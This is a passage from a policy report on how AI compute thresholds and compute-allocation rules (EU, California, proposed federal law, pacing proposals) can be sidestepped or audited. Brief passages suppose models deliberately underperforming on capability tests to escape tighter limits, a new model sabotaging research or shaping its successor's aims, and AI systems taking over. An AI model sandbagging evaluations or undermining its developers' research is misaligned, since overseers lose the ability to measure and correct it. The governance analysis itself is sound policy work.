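When legislators wrote the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Heim and Koessler gave a similar reason for counting only pre-training. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon use more compute than pre-training. If it did, a law that counted only pre-training would leave out most of the training compute.

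California and the EU add pre-training and reasoning training compute together, counting each operation equally. If an operation of reasoning training raises capability much more than one of pre-training, a model can improve greatly while its official total rises by only a tenth. Weighting the operations differently would help only if someone knew the right weights, and Epoch AI says the evidence for them is poor, in an article it wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has to comply with these laws, but the gap in the evidence seems real.

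Reward models, which are separate models that score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also use compute. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward model for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer may generate millions of responses to train one, and Epoch AI says current rules leave this compute out entirely. A developer could in principle put more of its computing budget into the reward model and less into the model it guides.

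### Synthetic data and discarded runs

Generating text takes about a third as much compute as training on it. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, 3 × 10^24 FLOP produces about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer kept only the best tenth and counted only the compute used to generate those tokens, the synthetic data would add 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the example, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by requiring developers to count the compute used to generate the rejected text as well.

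However, the guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is private. If the developer downloaded the same text from a public collection, its total would fall back to 9.5 × 10^24, even though the model would learn the same things. This makes some sense, since a provider can't easily know how much compute someone else used to generate a dataset. It also leaves a hypothetical loophole, in which a developer publishes its own dataset before training on it so that the compute used to generate it doesn't count.

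The example uses a lot of synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, a model known for relying on synthetic data, generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. At that ratio, the example's total would be 11.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still above the EU threshold of 10^25.

Counting tokens misses some of the ways developers now use synthetic data. They use models to filter and grade existing text, or to add intermediate steps to mathematics problems. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers had models write whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A marking scheme may take few operations to write but shape a long period of training.

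Neither the AI Act nor California's law mentions discarded training runs. On an ordinary reading, a run that the developer abandons before starting again from scratch doesn't count, because none of its computation goes into the finished model, even if it taught the engineers which settings to use. It is less clear how to count a restart from a saved copy. Suppose a run goes wrong after 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer returns to a copy saved at 3 × 10^24 and trains it with another 5 × 10^24. The finished model contains the results of 8 × 10^24 operations, but the developer has paid for 9 × 10^24, which is the figure an inspector would get from cloud bills.

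### Distillation and model expansion

DistilBERT, an early "student" model distilled from a larger "teacher", kept 97% of the teacher's performance with about 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would yield a student trained with 6 × 10^24, below every threshold in force. But DistilBERT was a small model for fairly simple language tasks, so this ratio may not carry over to the largest models.

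The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Counting all of it would overcorrect, because every student of a teacher above the threshold would also be above it, and the same training run would count again for each student. New York's legislature tried a middle course in June 2025. The bill it passed, which was later amended, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

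Pistillo and Villalobos worry most about teacher models that are themselves below the threshold, because then no regulator has looked at either the teacher or the student. They extend the point to kickstarting and reincarnation, in which an existing model speeds up another's reinforcement learning. They recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25 and fall under the EU presumption.

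Ten is the top of the range, so multiplying by it for every student would overstate the compute figure for many of them. If a teacher only halved the compute a student needed, and the correct figure was therefore 4 × 10^24, multiplying by ten would give a result five times too large.

In model expansion, the developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it and continues training, so the larger model doesn't have to learn everything again. It was unclear whether the 2023 order added the two stages together. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20–76% and would adjust the compute count for it. Suppose both stages together take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the larger model from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the saving was 20%, or 2.5 × 10^25 if it was 76%. The EU threshold lies between these figures, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the adjusted count exceeds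 it.

Developers have good commercial reasons to use these techniques. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, and smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. So a distilled model below a threshold is not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

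If a company can't estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

The limit for modifying a model is set as a share of the original model's training compute, so the company modifying it has a reason to estimate that compute on the high side. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP when that figure is known and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when it is not. The original developer has a reason to estimate the same compute on the low side. A regulator could compare the two companies' estimates.

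A threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute also allows more modification as models grow. A company could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold, to modify a model trained with 10^27 FLOP without becoming a provider in the EU. SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a minimum cost of $10 million. A fixed threshold becomes stricter as models grow, since 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model but 3% of that used for a 10^27 FLOP model.

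California's current law also has a gap, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company trains an openly available model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. Training the resulting model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither company seems to meet the definition. In the EU, the second company would become a provider because it used half as much compute as the original training.

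### Computing at the time of use

None of these laws counts the operations a model performs to answer questions after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

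Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's examples include OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which connects a model to external tools and data. The training compute does not change in either case.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators also consider the compute used to run a model after training. This would be hard to add to a training total, because the developer doesn't know in advance how customers will run the model, and two customers may run it very differently. The expense offers some protection, since few people would pay for a thousand times more compute on every request, but it offers less protection against someone who needs an answer to only one dangerous question.

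### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written. The bill would have classed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the threshold in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He granted that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

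Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for federal legislation because of the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control.

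Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, opposed the draft because he thought it unacceptable as a safety measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Unlike Sacks, who objected to how many models the bill would cover, these critics objected to what it would do to a covered model.

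Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cut-off, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (reported in EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

His point about cost is fair. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, so a 10^27 run would cost about $700 million. If compliance cost $1 million per model, it would add 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14% to that of the larger one. His word "eventually" also matters. With training compute growing 4.4-fold a year, the largest models move from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP in about three years, and smaller developers follow. Epoch AI projects over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, which implies even more above 10^25.

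The dispute also left open which compute would count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Congress adopted California's counting method, the model in the worked example would have 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fall outside the federal law, while the EU would count 12.5 × 10^24 FLOP and presume that the model posed systemic risk.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Four days after Sacks put the frontier at 10^27 FLOP, Anthropic published figures that make a threshold near that level look too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, gave Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

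backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further statement that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The EU would add any private synthetic data, so its totals for the same models could be higher.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, points out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But Anthropic's wording does include some models that pushed the frontier of capabilities, so some of the year's leading models were apparently below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Nesov also guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer training methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP.

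The proxy weakened here without anyone gaming it. Efficient training saves money and frees chips for other work, so a company has reason to pursue it whatever the law counts. Anthropic also published the figure voluntarily, weeks after circulating a bill with a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the states' 10^26. A company trying to stay under the states' threshold would be unlikely to propose a lower one. Very capable models still fall outside the state laws' definition, just as they would if the company had tried to avoid those laws.

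The disclosure also makes forecasts of how many models will be covered harder to use. Epoch AI projected the number of models above 10^26 from past growth, and other developers may well use more compute than Anthropic. But if leading companies can release frontier models below the threshold, the number above it no longer measures how many need attention.

Kaplan examined whether loss could be a better basis for limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories hold back at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when a developer finds a better method, even if compute stays the same, so it would reflect efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would entirely miss the improvement in a model like o1-high.

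### Has anyone sized a run to stay below a threshold?

There is no documented case of a developer sizing a training run to stay under a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos present all their techniques as potential loopholes. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues, reasonably, that the EU's threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous.

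If developers were limiting training compute to stay under the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, there would probably be a cluster of models just below it. The cluster would be hard to find because most developers don't publish their totals and outside estimates are rough. With an error of 30% in either direction, a model at 9.5 × 10^24 could appear anywhere from about 6.7 to 12.4 × 10^24. Similar errors could also have hidden a spike at 62.5% in the North American car labels. Even a visible cluster wouldn't establish the motive, since a company might have stopped there because of its budget. Internal planning documents would be much better evidence of motive.

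### Heim and Koessler's defence and the critics

Sara Hooker objects that many techniques dramatically improve performance without adding to training FLOP. The evidence since 2024 mostly supports her on this. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter before testing. A poor match between compute and risk is acceptable in a filter if the threshold is low enough to catch the dangerous models and the first step takes little effort.

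Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the practical case for such a filter. Without one, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which few startups could afford. The alternatives it considers, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, track performance less closely, and regulators can often measure them only after release. The article also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This argument is persuasive about fraud, but it doesn't apply to distillation or efficient training, which a company can use without lying.

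The EU and California laws don't quite follow this design. In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must meet the full set of duties unless it rebuts the presumption, so the threshold does more than select models for testing. California's law has no second stage for models below 10^26 FLOP, so they stay outside the definition even if they score well on dangerous tasks.

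An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered such a model. Besides models above a compute threshold, it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have kept up with better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict performance before training, and legislators dropped it. Transformer calls this kind of clause a fudge that may be worth having anyway.

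The remaining disagreement is whether to raise or lower the threshold. Raising it spares small developers, as Sacks wants, and in 2024 a supporter of thresholds could expect the largest models to stay well above the higher number. Lowering it keeps efficient models in scope, and Anthropic's disclosure makes this the stronger argument if the purpose is to catch dangerous capabilities. The burden on small developers would then depend on what the law requires of those who cross the threshold. A short notification at 10^25 FLOP would be a small burden, while a full set of evaluations and audits could be as harmful as Sacks fears.

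California may move away from the threshold for some duties. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators apply these standards to every developer, they will cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, but small companies will face the testing costs that thresholds were meant to spare them.

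## Limits and promises on how a company divides its computing power

A training compute threshold leaves out the experiments that lead to better training methods. A rule about compute shares can cover everything a company does with its chips, including those experiments. It can set a minimum share for safety research or a maximum share for research that makes models more capable.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

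In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

The wording allows very different amounts. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had on order. The 20% could be available in each of the four years, or spread across them as a single allotment. Because "to date" fixes the total in July 2023, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year, for 1,500 units over the four years.

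| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's total, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first year's total, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's total | 300 | 20% |

The words "to date" seem to rule out the last reading, although a headline figure of 20% suggests it. The promise also left open whether OpenAI had to offer the compute or make sure researchers used it. A team with 20 units reserved might have only enough engineers to use five.

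The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had always intended the 20% for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. A commitment is easier to meet when it covers a wider category of work. If alignment research uses 4% of a company's compute and the systems that screen for misuse use another 4%, counting both as safety doubles the share without any new research.

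The evidence that the team was short of computing power is fairly good, since Leike's public statement fits what Fortune's anonymous sources described. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company didn't publish its total computing power, the amount that safety work used, or a definition of safety work. The four-year period runs until July 2027, so on the company's reading of the promise, it could still be on course to keep it.

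### A proposal to log, publish and audit compute shares

In November 2026, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a system that would let outsiders check such figures. They published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* as a blog post (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and as a website with technical supplements (Dean and Larsen, 2026). They want companies to publish audited compute shares, and then to move compute away from research that improves AI capabilities.

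"Pacing" in the title means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. In an open letter that year, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had called for the tools to do this. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work, and warned that policymakers might adopt a flawed version if this wasn't settled. Larsen and Dean's proposal is specific enough to check step by step, though they published it quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

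Each company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job, the company also keeps the code, the data and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of automated work. For a job that runs a finished model, the log includes the model, the number of tokens and the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Under such an agreement, an auditor can see who used the model and how much, but not what they used it for.

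The company next converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. The most important category is capabilities research, which includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support either activity. Idle chips, such as spares and racks not yet in service, have their own category.

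The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute classified this way actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1% did, the chance would be 26% in any one report. The sample helps only if the company describes misclassified projects honestly enough for readers to recognise them as capabilities research.

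Larsen and Dean suggest putting these reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They hope chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

The last step is a check by an independent auditor. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor must separately confirm that the compute they can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. The second check is needed because an accurate breakdown of nine data centres is of little use if the research happens in a tenth data centre that the auditor can't see.

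### Where the estimates come from

Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect of their proposal with two sets of accounts. Both are made-up examples and not any company's records.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
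| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The summary figures for the shift, 64% to 20%, are inconsistent because the 20% includes customer data that feeds into training and the 64% doesn't. The share falls from 66% to 20% if both figures include that data, or from 64% to 19% if neither does. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, while other research gains 7 percentage points.

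Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve one another very quickly. The estimate is a rough forecast of a process nobody has fully observed, and it depends on how much research slows with less compute. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

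Dean and Larsen also claim that auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. They base this figure on reasoning about possible attacks and countermeasures, not on measurements from real audits. It also applies only with additional safeguards, because they consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown.

The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be at 21%, with 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most 15.9%. An auditor would need to specify which one a company had to meet.

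### Reaching 20% without cutting research

A company that uses 64 of its 100 units for capabilities research can get down to 20% in several ways:

| Change | Capabilities research | Total compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| Move 44 units to customers | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Add 220 units, all for customers | 64 | 320 | 20% |
| Relabel 44 units as other research | 64 (20 reported) | 100 | 20% (reported) |

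In the third row, the company has complied without giving up any experiments. To reach 15% this way, it would need about 427 units in total. Few companies could triple their compute overnight, but they can expand gradually. Suppose a company cuts its research to 20 units when the cap begins, and its total compute then triples every year. Its research can return to 64 units in about 13 months without ever exceeding 20% of the total. The extra customers also bring in revenue, which can pay for more chips.

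A 20% cap can still hold capabilities research below what it would otherwise have been. A company that was going to expand to 320 units anyway would have used about 205 of them for this research at its old 64% share. The cap limits it to 64, about 141 fewer. For a policy that aims to delay AI progress, this is the comparison that matters. But the cap doesn't guarantee that research falls below today's level, though a reader who sees the share drop from 64% to 20% might easily think so.

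Expansion becomes gaming when the company adds computing power mainly to raise the total. It could do this with old chips, as companies could under the AI Diffusion Rule's location shares, because Larsen and Dean's example counts idle compute in the total. A company at 21 units out of 100 could add five idle units and report 20% instead of 21%.

The cap as proposed doesn't seem to prevent this. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes it simply as a limit on the percentage of compute used for capabilities research. That percentage changes with the company's current total. If the cap were instead set against a fixed baseline, for example at 20% of the compute the company had in January 2027, the company in the third row of the table would have to cut its research to 20 units however much it expanded.

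The audit would at least provide the figures for such a rule, since Lifland wants auditors to verify a company's total compute as well as how it is divided. Regulators could also tighten the percentage as companies grow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals, recommends measuring the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjusting the required shares in response. This would catch a company that kept up the pace of its research by expanding, but only after its models had improved. It would also give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

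The period over which the cap applies also matters. If a cap of 15% applied to the yearly average, a company could use 5% of its computing power for capabilities research for ten months and 65% for the other two. Fortnightly limits would prevent this, but they would make it harder to schedule a large training run.

### Outside computing and the definition of capabilities work

A company can carry out two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen without telling an outright lie. It can have capabilities research done on someone else's computing power, which keeps it out of the company's accounts, or it can classify capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen would have companies state explicitly in each report that they are doing neither, so that a company doing either would have to make a false statement.

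The two problems are likely to occur together in customer service. An outside firm could pay to use a company's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the company. The company would log the work as serving a customer, which would be partly accurate. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. Larsen and Dean instead count customer use as capabilities compute if it feeds back into training, which requires tracing where the data went. Lifland adds that a company might use a rival's publicly available model for its own research, and the rival would then record that compute as customer service.

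Misclassification is harder to deal with because so much research has more than one purpose. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

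In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to find a better definition, under which restricting capabilities work would slow AI progress substantially even if companies redescribed their activities to avoid the label. They also want the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a project.

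Westover and Sheffield exempt some of an AI company's activities from the limit, including narrowly defined safety work and product development. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet all of these aims, but they argue that it would leave no compute for safety research outside the limit and would discourage companies from giving the public access to their models, which spreads both power and information. They would drop the exemptions if those proved too difficult to judge.

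In doubtful cases, the definition errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities research rather than missing real capabilities research. It largely ignores activities that use little compute, since misclassifying them barely changes the total. This approach makes the definition more robust but puts some safety research at a disadvantage. Suppose a company may use 20 units of compute for capabilities work, and a safety project that uses six units also improves its models slightly. If the project counts toward the cap, only 14 units remain for other capabilities work. A company that wanted to keep up with its rivals would probably cut the safety project first, even though the cap is meant partly to encourage safety research.

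The definition also has to account for discoveries that need very little compute. If a researcher can find a better training method with a few small experiments, a limit on compute barely restricts that work. Westover and Sheffield's assumption that small uses are negligible seems reasonable for today's research, which relies heavily on large experiments, but it would be less reasonable if companies learned to get the same results from smaller ones.

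### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A regulator can avoid defining capabilities research by setting minimums for other uses. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would require a company to use, for example, 70% of its compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else.

The safety minimum depends on companies publishing the results of the research and, by default, the code. A company that secretly did capabilities research with this compute would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. The auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than deciding what each project was for.

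A publication requirement might make safety research less relevant to the models that matter, because a company won't test safety methods on its most advanced code if it has to publish that code. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would first require companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety, which is low enough to do little damage even if they spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once they saw that it produced more safety progress than capabilities progress. Even then, the group assumes in its calculations that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them.

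These minimums make expansion a much more expensive way to comply. To keep 64 units of capabilities research within the remaining 5%, a company would need 1,280 units in total, and 320 of those would have to go to safety research. Each expansion would therefore lead to more safety research than it would under a cap alone.

The 70% and 25% minimums leave only 5% of compute for everything else. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% is idle because of spares, downtime and new equipment. A regulator would have to leave idle chips out of the total or choose lower minimums. If it left them out, it would also have to check that the chips a company called idle were actually idle.

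An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for a safety minimum. It compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Compute from either source increases safety directly by the same amount. Taking it from capabilities research also gives researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it delays the improved services that customers would get from better models. If those services are valuable enough, taking the compute from customers is the better choice.

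In Gan's baseline, where the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking compute from customers early reduces it to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This counts against the idea that capping capabilities research is essential, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan takes the initial risk as given, and the regulator in his model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, which may limit how much cutting capabilities research could achieve.

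### Delaying the use of new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes limiting time instead of compute. His principles for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the terms quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

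Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

A waiting period has no denominator, so a company can't shorten it by buying more chips. The hard part is deciding which models have to wait and when the period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a detailed version in which the period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. Until the period ends, the developer may only test that version for safety or continue training it. Any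 further training produces a new version with a new hash, so a developer can't submit a hash early and swap in a better model later.

This version also covers a whole model family once any member is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose "substantially" means 10 points on some test, and a developer follows that model with a series of versions that each improve by 3 points. The fourth version is 12 points ahead of the model that waited, so annawang's rule covers the whole family. If the rule compared each version only with the one before, none of them would ever have to wait.

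The wait delays each model without limiting how many are in the queue. A developer that produces a better version every month will still get a better one every month after the first 60 days, only two months later than before. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason for the modest delay in their results, since research continues with an approved model that is only slightly behind. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

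| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
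| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The cap looks much stronger here, but the milestones differ and the estimates aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and the other figures come from the project's staff, who favour a cap. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A longer wait, such as the nine months suggested in the AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, would narrow the gap.

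According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap slows progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas a delay has more effect once AI systems do much of the research themselves, a period the group considers more dangerous. A delay also postpones the point at which a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own aims. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object to a delay, since on their view it would have little downside. In their comparison, elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

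A delay would still require compute audits to check that no internal job was running a new model early and that the records included every chip. Lifland also warns against delaying only the training of new models, because researchers would keep improving their methods and could apply all the improvements at once when training resumed. He estimates that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

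Others would rather restrict a company only when there is evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes setting thresholds for risky automated research and moving compute to other uses only after a company crosses one, because slower progress could also delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei wants the government to be able to block individual models that pose an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on such decisions. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval on weak evidence. Thieves could also steal a company's research methods even if the company never used the resulting model.

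## What the cases have in common and where compute differs

In all eight cases, a rule uses a number as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as factory jobs or the danger posed by an AI model. The table shows how the number stopped matching the rule's aim in each case.

| Case | Measured quantity | Aim of the rule | How the two came apart | Documented or hypothetical | What the regulator did next |
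|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American cars | Regional share of a car's cost | Regional jobs and factories | Foreign content inside qualifying parts counted as regional | Lawful use of the treaty; total amount unknown | NAFTA traced listed imports; the USMCA went back to roll-up, at 75% |
| A higher required percentage | The same share, raised from 62.5% to 75% | More regional parts | Importers who paid the duty no longer needed regional parts | Duty payments documented; loss of content only modelled | The US added a 25% duty, which made qualifying worth more |
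| Phones in Indonesia, oil in Brazil | Points or money invested; promised local purchases | Local industry and skills | App academies earned imported iPhones a 40% score; oil companies promised more than they delivered | Documented, though some companies had promised in good faith | Indonesia demanded more investment; Brazil stopped scoring promises |
| Radio and streaming | Share of songs played or titles offered | Audiences for national works | Stations played French songs early in the morning and repeated a few hits | Documented for radio, hypothetical for streaming | France set a two-minute minimum and limited the credit for hits |
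| AI chip exports | Speed and data rates of a single chip | Limiting Chinese military and surveillance use | Nvidia lowered one specification and kept others | Documented and lawful | The US changed the measure three times |
| Chip quotas | Computing power by country, or as a share | Keeping the largest clusters in trusted countries | Idle chips could pad a home total, and small orders were exempt | Mostly hypothetical; purchases through foreign subsidiaries documented | The US began withdrawing the national quotas before companies had to comply |
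| Training thresholds | Operations used to train one model | Finding models that may be dangerous | Better methods gave more capability per operation | Documented, but without gaming; deliberate avoidance hypothetical | The EU and California have kept their thresholds |
| Shares of a company's compute | Percentage used for safety or capabilities research | More safety research or slower AI progress | OpenAI's safety team reportedly never came close to 20%; a growing company could meet a cap without cutting research | Shortfall reported by insiders; caps hypothetical | No regulator had a role, though US senators questioned OpenAI |

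### Six kinds of response

The most open way to respond to a percentage rule is to choose which formula applies. A pump exporter can pick the build-down formula over the build-up one, and Apple picked Indonesia's investment route over the routes that scored the phone itself. An AI developer's choice between the two estimation methods the EU accepts matters less, because both are meant to estimate the same quantity.

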